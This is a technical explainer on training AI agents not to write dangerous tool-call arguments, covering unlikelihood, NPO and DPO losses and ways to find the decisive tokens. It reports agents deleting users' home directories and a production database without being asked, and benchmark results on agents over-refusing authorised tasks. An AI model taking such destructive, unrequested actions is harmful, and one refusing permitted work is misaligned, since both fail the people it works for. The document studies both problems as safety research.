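# Penalising only the dangerous arguments of an AI agent's tool call

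## Tool calls as text, and how a model is trained not to make one

A tool call is structured text, usually a tool's name followed by named arguments, that a program executes for a language model. AI agents delete files, send emails and run shell commands by writing such calls. A harmful call can look almost exactly like a harmless one. A call that erases a company's records may differ from one that empties a scratch folder only in the last part of a path, and an email that leaks a contract may differ from a routine one only in its recipient.

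Developers who want to train a model not to make a harmful tool call can lower the probability of the call's whole text, or only of the part that makes it harmful. Penalising the whole text may make the model worse at using the tool, or less likely to use it at all. Few researchers have directly compared the two approaches on tool calls, so much of the evidence comes from related problems: secure code generation, machine unlearning (removing specific knowledge or behaviour from a trained model) and mathematical reasoning.

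### From text to action

The program that executes the calls is called the harness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for coding agents. The harness gives the model a description of each available tool. When the model writes a call, the harness may first ask the user to approve it. It then runs the operation with the user's privileges and adds the result to the text the model receives next. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. Some tools do one fixed job, such as reading or editing a file. A shell tool accepts any command line as its argument, which makes it far more useful and much harder to police.

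Harnesses filter shell commands, mostly by matching their text against patterns. Zhong and colleagues point out that the same program can have quite different effects depending on its arguments and the state of the machine, so a filter that allows routine deletions may also allow a dangerous one. This is one reason to want a model that rarely writes dangerous arguments.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classes a tool as destructive if it makes a change nobody can take back, by removing data, reaching other people or moving money. Sending an email counts because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to the sender's mailbox.

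Now take an agent whose user asks it to clear an application's temporary files. The agent has a tool called `delete_path`, which removes a directory and everything inside it, and the agent writes:

```
{"name": "delete_path", "arguments": {"path": "/srv/app/tmp"}}
```

The directories `cache` and `data` are next to `tmp`. Deleting `cache` is also safe, because the application can rebuild its files, but deleting `data` is catastrophic, because it holds the only copy of the customers' records. The calls to delete the three directories differ only in the last segment of the path.

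### How a model writes the call

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and are often words or parts of words. For simplicity, let `tmp`, `cache` and `data` be one token each, although real models may split a path segment into several tokens or merge it with the punctuation around it. The model produces the call one token at a time, each based on the context, which is all the text it has received or written so far: the system instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the results of earlier calls and the beginning of the present one.

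From the context the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers for the current position. (Every layer of the network has one; the one that matters here comes out of the last layer.) Each token in the vocabulary has a list of numbers of its own, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

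$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between logits matter, so the logit of `data` can stand at zero. Suppose that the model has just written `/srv/app/` and that every token outside the three candidates has a negligible probability:

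| Last segment | What the call deletes | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tmp` | the temporary files, as the user asked | 3.81 | 0.90 |
| `cache` | files that the application can rebuild | 1.39 | 0.08 |
| `data` | the only copy of the customers' records | 0.00 | 0.02 |

(The exponentials of the three logits are about 45, 4 and 1, which add up to 50.)

A program then picks a token. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, one call in fifty deletes the records. If it always takes the most likely token, it picks `tmp` every time in this context, though a longer log file or a differently worded request would change the hidden state and therefore the probabilities. The program adds the token to the context, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. The closing quotation mark and brackets are about as likely after `data` as after `tmp`, because the call is correctly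 formatted either way.

The probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If every token outside the last segment had a probability of 1, the catastrophic call would have a probability of 0.02. If the model had only an even chance of calling `delete_path` at all, that probability would fall to 0.01.

### Destructive calls in use

Coding agents have made errors of this shape on people's own machines. In December 2025 a user reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had erased the home directory of a Mac while cleaning up an old code repository. Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the command, which Claude had afterwards picked out of the user's log:

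```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The program `rm`, with these flags, deletes directories and their contents without a confirmation prompt. The first three arguments look like ordinary project folders. The fourth, a tilde and a slash, stands for the user's home directory. Without the fourth argument, the command would have deleted only the three folders.

Zhong and colleagues include this case (listed as an appended slash, without the tilde) in a collection of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", did not escape the character, and so deleted the home directory. In a third, the danger came from the context rather than from any character in the command. An agent ran a command to delete everything in the current folder, which would have been fine in the build folder where it was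 supposed to be working. But after an interruption the shell was no longer in that folder, and the command ran at the root of the project.

Researchers collected these 290 user reports, 205 of them from GitHub issues. The reports can't show how often such incidents happen, because users who don't lose files have nothing to post. The researchers counted 158 as confirmed harm and the rest as demonstrated attacks or as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then used an agent to label the reports and reviewed its output.

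Zhong and colleagues found that the model had taken a wrong action in 130 reports. It pursued the wrong goal in 76 of them, went beyond the scope of the task in 50 and used a tool incorrectly in 27 (one report can count more than once). A better argument could have fixed many of the calls with too wide a scope or a badly quoted path, but it would do little when an agent deletes files that the user asked it to archive.

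PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database to a tool call that would have been wrong with any identifier. According to its founder's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, an agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only the staging environment, where developers test changes. The company later got its data back. The call did contain a dangerous identifier, but nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

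The best-documented case from 2026 of a mistake in the target itself is one that OpenAI confirmed. In July it acknowledged that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining HOME, the environment variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory itself by mistake. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのCodexに不具合、ホームディレクトリを削除する恐れ* (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, this happened when the user had granted full access and no sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files a command can touch) was in place. OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and said they should not happen even in full-access mode.

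A similar story from August relies on a single Reddit post. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes how an agent mistook a user's profile folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and deleted the folder.

### Losses that teach a call and losses that suppress one

What a model writes in a given context depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each meant to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model's probabilities are far from what the trainer wants. In the formulas below, $x$ is the context before the call, $y$ is the call, $T$ is its number of tokens, and $y_t$ is its token at position $t$. The model assigns $y_t$ the probability $p_t$, given $x$ and the earlier tokens of the call. Logarithms are natural.

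Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way to teach a model by example, uses calls that the trainer wants to see more of:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

The loss $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to every token in the example, and it grows as any token becomes less likely. The token `tmp`, with probability 0.90, contributes about 0.105. When trainers penalise bad calls, they often add this loss on good examples to keep the penalty from damaging other behaviour. The added loss is called a retain term.

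Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from text that should not appear:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log (1 - p_t)$$

Here $y$ is a bad call and $1 - p_t$ is the probability that the model writes something other than the bad token at position $t$. A token adds almost nothing to the loss $L_{\text{UL}}$ if the model already avoids it, but its contribution grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. The token `data` has probability 0.02 and adds only 0.02 to the loss, but it would add 0.69 if its probability were 0.50.

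Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues in 2024, also needs only the bad call, but it measures the model against a fixed point:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole call under the model in training, the product of all its $p_t$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the same call under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The logistic function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The trainer chooses the positive number $\beta$, which sets how sharply the loss $L_{\text{NPO}}$ responds to a departure from the reference. At the start the two models agree, so the fraction equals 1 and the loss is $(2/\beta)\log 2$. As the bad call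 becomes much rarer than it was under the reference, the loss falls towards zero and the penalty weakens. Kovalenko and Redchych say the reference model is there to keep suppression from growing unchecked.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, works on pairs:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

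Here $y^{+}$ is the chosen call, which the trainer prefers, and $y^{-}$ is the rejected call. The other symbols are as in NPO, and $\beta$ again sets the sharpness. The loss $L_{\text{DPO}}$ falls as the gap between the two calls' log-probabilities grows beyond its value in the reference model. If `tmp` is the chosen segment, `data` is the rejected one, and only that token counts, the gap starts at log 45, or 3.81. If training halved the probability of `data` and left that of `tmp` unchanged, the gap would widen by 0.69, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss would drop from 0.693 to 0.659.

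All of these losses can work from a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own calls and scores what comes out. In the simplest version, the policy gradient, the trainer subtracts a baseline, such as the average score in that context, from the score of each call. The difference is the advantage $A$, and the loss for one sampled call is

$$L_{\text{PG}} = -A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

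$L_{\text{PG}}$ is the supervised fine-tuning loss weighted by $A$ when $A$ is positive. A negative $A$ flips the sign, so the training step lowers the probability of the sampled call. If deleting `tmp` or `cache` scores 1 and deleting `data` scores −10, the average score is 0.78. Each safe call then has an advantage of 0.22, and the catastrophic one has an advantage of −10.78. This version applies the same advantage to every token of the call.

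Trainers can apply any of these losses to agents. Kovalenko and Redchych tried unlikelihood, NPO and DPO on small models that handle calendars, email and online shopping. They started each method from a supervised fine-tuned model and applied the penalty at the exact point in the conversation where the bad action occurred.

As written, though, each formula covers the whole call. Penalising every token of the call that deletes `data` also penalises the name `delete_path`, the path `/srv/app/` and the closing brackets, all of which the agent needs to delete `tmp`. A trainer can leave tokens out of the sum, so the questions are which tokens to penalise and how that choice affects safe uses of the tool.

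## Which tokens make a call dangerous

A trainer has to know which part of a call makes it dangerous in order to penalise only that part. A token is decisive if replacing it, in the same context, makes the call safe, such as `data` in the call that deletes `/srv/app/data`. The call's other tokens are shared, because the safe call contains them too.

### The replacement test

Some replacements make a call safe only by breaking it or changing what it does. Removing the last bracket makes a call harmless because the harness can't parse it. Changing `delete_path` to the name of a tool that lists files also makes it harmless, but the call no longer deletes the files the user wants deleted. The replacement therefore has to produce a valid call that does what the user asked.

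Let $H(x, y)$ be 1 if running the call $y$ in context $x$ would do unacceptable harm, and 0 otherwise. A set $D$ of tokens in a dangerous call $y$ is decisive if replacing all of $D$ can give a valid, useful call $y'$ with $H(x, y') = 0$, but replacing only part of $D$ cannot. The replacement may be longer or shorter than $D$.

The definition uses sets of tokens because a call can contain several arguments that are each dangerous on their own. If an agent writes `rm -rf /srv/app/data /home`, correcting only one path still leaves a catastrophic command, so testing one token at a time would find no decisive token.

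The tokens that make a call dangerous often look harmless. In the command that erased a Mac's home directory, the dangerous part was `~/`. A reviewer would probably notice `rm -rf` first, but the agent also needed `rm -rf` to delete the three project folders.

Tokens that differ between a safe and a dangerous text aren't always what makes it dangerous either. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) compared secure and vulnerable versions of the same program. In their example, the two versions differ only in encryption key length, 2048 bits against an inadequate 1024. Most of their pairs are messier, and the changed tokens make up about 9% of a program on average. They took the pairs from GitHub code changes and used an automatic analyser to confirm that each change fixed a vulnerability, because earlier datasets had wrongly labelled code as vulnerable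 when the edit had nothing to do with security. But a change that fixes a vulnerability may also include an unrelated edit. Tool calls have the same problem if, for example, a tool takes a free-text `reason` argument that varies from call to call.

### Comparing a dangerous call with a safe one

A diff finds decisive tokens with the least computation. It lines up two token sequences and marks where they differ. He et al. used a standard Python library for this. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and groups the differing tokens into spans.

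Kovalenko and Redchych instead mark one continuous span of the bad turn. It starts at the first token that diverges from the good turn and stops before the longest ending that the two turns share. Suppose that the deletion tool has two more arguments:

```
dangerous: {"path": "/srv/app/data", "recursive": true, "log": false}
safe:      {"path": "/srv/app/tmp", "recursive": true, "log": true}
```

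A diff of these calls marks `data` and `false`. The span covers everything from `data` to `false`, even though the safe call needs most of what lies between them. Both methods mark the logging option, which doesn't make the call dangerous.

Stopping the span before the shared ending matters. In the first round of training, Kovalenko and Redchych extended the span to the end of the turn, so the penalty also fell on the tag that closes a call. Models trained with NPO and DPO then left between 29% and 68% of their tool calls unclosed. These failures can't all be attributed to the span, because the round also had two errors in how the losses used the reference model and $\beta$.

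Either method needs a pair of calls that differ only in the tokens that make one of them dangerous, and such pairs are rare in ordinary agent records. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a study of detecting harmful behaviour from a model's internal states, had to discard most of its candidates because the unsafe run differed from any benign one in several ways. For unsafe tool use, it relied on a dataset whose unsafe runs are altered benign ones. A trainer can similarly make a pair from a single call by editing a dangerous call into a safe one and recording which tokens the edit replaced.

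### Asking a judge

A person or another model could also directly mark the tokens that make a call dangerous. Existing labels for agents are usually coarser. *ToolSafe* (2026) sorts unsafe calls into four patterns, including a benign tool with risky arguments, but its safety labels apply to a whole step of the agent's work.

Judging whether a tool call is dangerous takes more information than the call itself contains. *Lumen-bench* (2026) starts from 17,791 cases in which a model called a tool. Excluding calls to a read-only tool leaves 16,878, and requiring at least one non-empty argument leaves 16,822. Both filters use only the call, so the remaining calls include harmless ones. For example, a model asked to delete subpoenaed evidence might instead call a tool to alert the compliance department. The last stage therefore gives a judge model the user's request, the reply and the call together.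 Anyone marking individual tokens would need at least as much information.

### Measuring where things go wrong

Researchers in mathematical reasoning have tested replacement directly. They stop a model partway through a solution, let it finish from that point many times (each attempt is a rollout), and count how often it reaches the right answer. If the success rate drops sharply after a particular token, that token probably caused the failure. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search that repeatedly splits a solution into shorter pieces to find the single tokens that sharply change the success rate.

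*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) ran 64 rollouts from every token of 200 wrong solutions to find the first token from which no rollout succeeded and after which the success rate stayed below 5%. When the model was forced to write a different token there, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and over 90% of the problems had at least one correct solution in 64 attempts. Replacing almost any token might have helped a little, since it gives the model another chance. *Finding the Cracks* (2026), which finds critical tokens by a different method, compared replacing them with replacing random tokens and found that replacing critical tokens improved accuracy significantly more.

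Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, add a statistical test, so that chance variation between rollouts doesn't count as a collapse. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of $N$ rollouts that succeed after token $t$, they mark the token when

$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1}) + \hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{N}}$$

The same test would work on the deletion call. Before the last segment of the path, 98% of continuations are safe. After `data`, none are, assuming the model then closes the call. That drop of 0.98 is well above the threshold, which is about 0.13 with 64 rollouts. Rollouts would also take much less compute here than in mathematics, where Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 combinations of model and problem. A call is short, and a program can check its path without waiting for a final answer.

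However, the token that causes a failure may come well before the visible mistake. Lin and colleagues found that this token differed from the error marked by human annotators in 65% of wrong solutions to grade-school problems and 87% of those to harder ones. An agent that reasons before it acts might write "the data folder is out of date, so I'll remove it" and then copy the name into the call. Rollouts would identify the reasoning as the cause, but the replacement test would still identify `data`, because it treats the reasoning as fixed context. A penalty on `data` would then target the copied name, although the model had already made the mistake in its reasoning.

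### Comparing two reference models

Running rollouts from every token in a large dataset takes a lot of computation, so Lin and colleagues also trained one model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones, and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to each token. For grade-school problems, this took as little as 0.002% of the computation that rollouts needed.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, apply a similar idea to safety. Their method, TOSS, is meant for developers who fine-tune a safe chat model on a dataset that contains some harmful examples. They make two copies of the model. They fine-tune one on harmful answers, which degrades its safety, and the other on good examples of the intended task. Each token in the developer's dataset then gets the score

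$$S_t = \log p_t^{\text{harm}} - \log p_t^{\text{task}}$$

where $p_t^{\text{harm}}$ and $p_t^{\text{task}}$ are the probabilities of the token under the safety-degraded model and the task model. This is the task model's loss on the token minus the safety-degraded model's loss. If the safety-degraded model gave `data` a probability of 0.30 and the task model gave it 0.01, the score would be log 30, or 3.4. A token that both models find equally likely scores zero. TOSS ranks every token in the dataset and drops the top 10% from the training loss. It doesn't penalise them.

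In the main test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole dataset, which by definition scores 50:

| Method | Anthropic safety prompts | HEx-PHI harmful requests | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, which drops whole examples | 58.2% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
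| TOSS, which drops tokens | 88.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |

A version of TOSS that averaged its scores over each example and dropped whole examples did substantially worse, which suggests that working on individual tokens helped. But these win rates are relative to a model whose safety had badly deteriorated. TOSS won 90.8% of comparisons on HEx-PHI in a separate test that included a category of harm the safety-degraded model had not seen in training. A keyword check still counted 53% of the attacks on the TOSS model as successful, compared with 88% for ordinary fine-tuning.

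A more basic problem with using the score to locate decisive tokens is that it measures only how strongly a token is associated with harmful data. In examples from Li and colleagues, TOSS removed tokens from the phrase "breaking safes" but also tokens with no harmful content. If the harmful examples contained more deletions than the good ones, the tool name `delete_path` might get a high score. To avoid this, the two datasets would need to use each tool about equally often.

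The result also depends on the safety-degraded model. When Li and colleagues cut its training set from 1,300 harmful examples to 500, the win rate of a Llama 2 model on HEx-PHI fell from about 70% to 44%, lower than with no selection. Retraining the safety-degraded model twice on the examples with the highest-scoring tokens raised the win rate to 74%.

All of these results come from chat, where the harm is in the wording of an answer. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that safety in text does not transfer to tool calls, and *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) finds that refusing in words is only partly linked to refraining from a call, and that the link varies between models. TOSS might still find dangerous arguments if both of its reference models were trained on tool calls, but its success in chat is weak evidence that it would.

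### When the danger is something missing

A call can be dangerous because of what the model left out. An SQL command that deletes rows needs a WHERE clause to limit which rows it deletes, and many command-line programs need the flag `--dry-run` to preview their effects without carrying them out. The table compares what a diff marks in such calls with what the replacement test finds, for quoted arguments. It assumes that the user asked for the safe version and that each word, flag, path and quotation mark is a separate token.

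| Dangerous argument | Safe argument | Marked by a diff in the dangerous call | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"DELETE FROM sessions"` | `"DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expired = 1"` | nothing | the closing quote |
| `"purge-logs --all"` | `"purge-logs --all --dry-run"` | nothing | the closing quote |
| `"/srv/app"` | `"/srv/app/build"` | nothing | the closing quote |
| `"rm -rf tests/ ~/"` | `"rm -rf tests/"` | `~/` | `~/` |

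In the first three rows, the safe argument contains every token of the dangerous one, in the same order. The diff matches the two closing quotes and marks the safe call's extra tokens as an insertion. A masked penalty based on that diff would multiply the loss on every token of the dangerous call by zero, so the call would receive no penalty.

But after `/srv/app`, the model can still add `/build`. The call becomes dangerous when the model closes the quotation mark, and rollouts would show the collapse at that token. If the missing flag belongs in the middle of a command, the token that makes the call dangerous is whichever one the model wrote in the flag's place.

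Applied literally, the span rule of Kovalenko and Redchych also marks no tokens in these cases, because the closing quote is both the first divergence and part of the shared ending. They make an exception for a related omission, a turn that stops before a required call, and mark the premature end-of-turn token. A trainer could extend this exception by always marking the first token where the dangerous call departs from the safe one, even if the same token appears later in the safe call. This would penalise a closing quote, which every call needs, so the penalty would need to affect only contexts like this one.

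When one token is replaced, the rest of the call has to be free to change. For example, if a query omits its `WHERE` clause, replacing the closing quote with `WHERE` doesn't produce a valid query until the model has written a condition. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) takes this approach in mathematics by replacing one token of a correct solution and letting the model write everything after it. It calls the original token critical if all reasonable alternatives lead to a wrong answer. That criterion would be too strict for safe tool calls. `tmp` would not count as critical because `cache` is also safe, even though `data` destroys the records.

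### Spelling and tokenisation

`rm` treats the flags `-rf`, `-fr` and `-r -f` the same. If the dangerous call uses one spelling and its safe counterpart uses another, a diff marks the flags as well as the path. Parsing both commands into a standard form removes the false difference, but the trainer then has to trace the remaining difference back to the tokens the model wrote. Making the safe call by editing the dangerous one avoids the problem.

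The mask also depends on the model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose that `customers` holds the real records and `custom_tmp` is a scratch folder. One tokeniser might treat `customers` as a single token, while another splits it into `custom` and `ers`. With the second, both names share `custom`, so only `ers` is decisive. If the two names started differently, a diff would mark every token of the dangerous one, even though the first token had in effect settled which name the model would write.

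A mask made for one tokeniser doesn't work with another. Li and colleagues could reuse the tokens they selected with Llama-3-8B on two smaller models because all three share a tokeniser. A trainer who needs masks for several model families can mark characters instead of tokens, then convert the marks for each model. Some tokens will straddle the edge of the marked text, such as one that combines the end of a path with the closing quote, and the trainer has to decide whether to penalise them.

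### When the context makes the call wrong

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a draft contract to the team. Maria was on the team last week, but an earlier message says she has left for a competitor. If the agent includes her address, the replacement test still works because removing the address makes the call safe, so a mask can mark the address. But the mask doesn't record why the address is dangerous. If the training examples only penalise Maria's address, the model can reduce the loss by never emailing her, even when she is the right recipient. One way to teach the difference is to train on pairs of examples that have the same call but different contexts.

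Other calls are dangerous even though no argument is wrong. Kovalenko and Redchych include errors such as deleting something before the user has confirmed, sending the same message twice, and changing a record using a guessed identifier, which may be correct, without reading the record first. An unconfirmed deletion can match the confirmed one token for token. In the safe turn, the agent asks the user a question instead, so the safe and dangerous turns differ from the start and the span covers nearly the whole call.

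Choosing the wrong tool leads to much the same result. If a user asks an agent to archive a folder and it calls `delete_path`, the first decisive token is the tool's name, and changing the path wouldn't fix the call. A masked penalty then falls directly on the token the trainer wanted to protect. If the agent shouldn't have called any tool, as when PocketOS's agent deleted a storage volume that nobody had asked it to touch, the decisive token is the one that opens the call.

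Sometimes the harm comes from several calls together. An agent might delete a backup because the original still exists, and later delete the original because it believes there is a backup. Either deletion would have been fine without the other. The replacement test treats earlier calls as part of the context, so it flags only the second deletion, though preventing the first would also have saved the data. The test does even worse when an agent leaks a secret in fragments over several emails, because each email may contain too little to do harm by itself.

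A mask can isolate the dangerous tokens when the user's request has a safe call that uses the same tool in the same context and differs in only a few tokens. Whether the model learns the right lesson from those tokens depends on how often they would be harmless in other contexts, which a trainer can estimate by keeping the call fixed and changing the context. Hardly any request justifies deleting `~/`, so a penalty that spreads to other contexts would do little damage. But Maria's address is harmless in most emails, and a command to delete everything in the current folder is fine in a build folder and disastrous at the root of a project. In these cases the danger depends on how the argument relates to the context, which a list of token positions can't express.

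## What it means to suppress safe uses of the same tool, and how to measure it

A penalty on the call that deletes `/srv/app/data` can also make an agent worse at safe deletions with the same tool. This loss is collateral suppression. To measure it, a trainer needs a control, which is a second model that starts from the same weights and trains for the same number of steps on the same good examples, but without the penalty. The trainer then gives both models tasks that the tool can complete safely. If the control completes a share $s_{\text{control}}$ of them and the penalised model a share $s_{\text{penalty}}$, the collateral suppression is

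$$C = s_{\text{control}} - s_{\text{penalty}}$$

The model before training is a poor baseline, because the good examples change it too. If the original model completed 90% of the safe tasks, the control completes 95% and the penalised model 90%, the penalty seems harmless next to the original model but has lowered completion by five points relative to the control. Good examples can also do damage. Kovalenko and Redchych traced a drop in a small model's tool calling, from 88.0% to 31.4% on part of a public benchmark, to refusals in its training data. A trainer without a control might have blamed that drop on a penalty.

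The trainer also has to count the dangerous calls that both models make. A penalty too weak to change anything causes no collateral suppression.

### Four ways to lose a safe call

Suppose that a user asks the agent to delete the temporary files in `/srv/app/tmp` and has already confirmed the deletion. The agent can fail in at least four ways:

| Form of suppression | What the agent does | What a test has to check |
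|---|---|---|
| It no longer calls the tool | explains how to delete the files by hand | whether there is a call |
| It avoids the correct argument | deletes `cache` and leaves `tmp` | the value of the argument |
| It writes a malformed call | leaves out a closing bracket | whether the harness can parse the call |
| It asks or refuses without need | asks the user to confirm again | whether the context had already settled the question |

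*Before Retrieval Begins* reports an experiment that illustrates the first form. The researchers asked seven models to summarise web pages, and the models called a retrieval tool on 95% to 100% of these harmless requests. The researchers then fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models made fewer calls on harmful requests and still used the tool for harmless ones, but not every model kept its harmless tool use. If only calls on harmful requests were counted, a model that had stopped using the tool altogether would look safe. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on refusals rather than a penalty on calls, but a penalty also needs to be checked on harmless requests.

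A model can also start calling all of its tools less often. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal states, which is a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. Subtracting it removed 93% to 100% of the calls that seven models would otherwise have made on ordinary requests. Subtracting a random direction of the same size removed 5% of calls in Mistral-Small-3.2 but 74% in Qwen3.5-9B, so in some models much of the effect may come from any large disturbance. If a penalty changed a model's internal states in the same way, the model would also make fewer calls to tools that the penalty didn't target. A test therefore also needs to include safe tasks that use other tools.

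When an agent avoids only a particular argument, the problem is easier to miss because the agent still makes a valid call. In another project, `data` may hold downloaded test files that a script can fetch again, so deleting it is safe. A model that has learned never to delete anything called `data` will fail to delete it there too. A test will reveal this failure only if it includes safe tasks that require the penalised value.

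A fall in dangerous calls can hide a loss of useful work. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes an experiment that restored an internal refusal signal, which had weakened when models chose actions. In four of five models, this reversed only a minority of unsafe calls, mostly by removing the call rather than making it safe. If the user wanted something harmless, removing the call prevents the harm but leaves the work undone. A trainer should therefore count the dangerous calls that became safe separately from those that disappeared.

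### Fixed text and live runs

The test that needs the least compute uses fixed text. The trainer feeds the model the context and a recorded safe call, one token at a time, and measures the probability the model gives each next token in the call. In a live run, the model writes its own calls, a harness executes them in a test environment, and the trainer checks the result.

Measuring loss on recorded text can hide a large drop in how often the agent uses the tool. Suppose a penalty halves the probability that the agent opens a call but changes nothing after that. On a recorded call of 20 tokens, the average loss per token rises by only 0.035 (log 2 divided by 20), but in live runs the agent makes half as many deletions. Small errors also add up over a session. If a task needs 50 calls to all be correct, lowering the chance of a correct call from 99.9% to 99% cuts the task's success rate from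 95% to 61%.

The probability of the recorded call can also fall when safe use hasn't been suppressed. A penalised agent might list a folder's contents before deleting it, which makes the recorded call less likely at that point, although the user still gets what they asked for. And if the probability of `tmp` falls from 0.90 to 0.60, a program that always takes the most likely token still picks `tmp`.

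But live runs are bad at finding rare events. If training cuts the probability of `data` from one in ten thousand to one in a million, a few hundred runs will probably show no catastrophe before or after. Measuring token probabilities on fixed text shows the change immediately, and shows which token it affected. The trainer still needs live runs to learn whether users lose anything.

Live runs also need a way to decide whether a call did harm. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) does this without a judge model. It compares the state of the environment before and after each function runs, using 5,188 recorded traces and 2,041 successful probe calls, to identify which functions change anything and what they change. People decided only which changes count as destructive, following Kovalenko and Redchych's definition. A state comparison can detect a deleted folder whatever command the agent used, but it can't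 show whether the user authorised the deletion.

### Safe tasks that resemble dangerous ones

Collateral suppression is most likely to show up in safe tasks that resemble the penalised calls. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) includes such tasks in families of four that share the same tools and workflow. In one family, the agent has to add a $50,000 invoice to a budget log. One version uses alarming words like "inject" and "fabricated", but keeps the log in a sandbox for testing. Another sounds like routine audit preparation, but has the agent upload an altered record to the company's real financial system. The third is openly harmful. The fourth is plainly harmless and helps show whether the agent can do the work at all.

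Language models wrote the tasks, starting from harmful ones, and checked them. Human annotators reviewed 2,787 families of tasks. The test suite has 1,000 families, or 4,000 tasks. One automatic score measures how well the agent handled the task, and another measures how risky its executed calls were. Yang and colleagues separately define over-refusal as failing an authorised task by refusing, stopping or avoiding a necessary step while a safe way forward is still open. An ordinary mistake doesn't count unless the record shows that the agent misjudged safety or permission.

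They tested 17 combinations of models and harnesses, including these:

| Model | Authorised but risky-looking tasks completed | Unauthorised but routine-looking tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The main results don't include an over-refusal rate, so low completion could reflect mistakes as well as refusals. Caution seems to explain much of it, since the uncensored Qwen model completed far more of the authorised tasks than the other Qwen model. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 on safety and completed twice as many authorised tasks, so that level of safety doesn't require completing as few as GPT-5.5 did.

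The completion scores are rough. When several people scored the same run for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the same score only 49.6% of the time. A language model also simulated the tools' results. Of the 1,000 families, 507 concern cybercrime, so AgentBoundary is better suited to measuring needless refusals than accidental deletions.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studies accidents. It takes 40 desktop tasks that its agent could already complete and makes 45 riskier versions by changing the files or settings but not the user's instruction. Every version still has a safe solution. In one, the agent has to clear YouTube from a browsing history that now also contains two unrelated addresses with "youtube" in them. In another, it has to export a document to PDF where a file with the same name already exists. A program checks that the agent finished the task and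 left everything else intact.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely (62.2%). It also completed the other 17, but broke a safety condition in each. It did worst where the danger was overwriting or deleting something. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a guardrail, a second model that could block an action before it ran. Unsafe completions fell to 15, because the guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another. Safe completions stayed at 28, because the guardrail also stopped a run that had previously succeeded safely.

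The same guardrail had classified 79.9% of 324 single actions correctly, so its accuracy on isolated steps made little difference to whole tasks. But OSGuard's agent clicks and types on a screen, so a trainer would have to adapt the tasks for an agent that writes named arguments.

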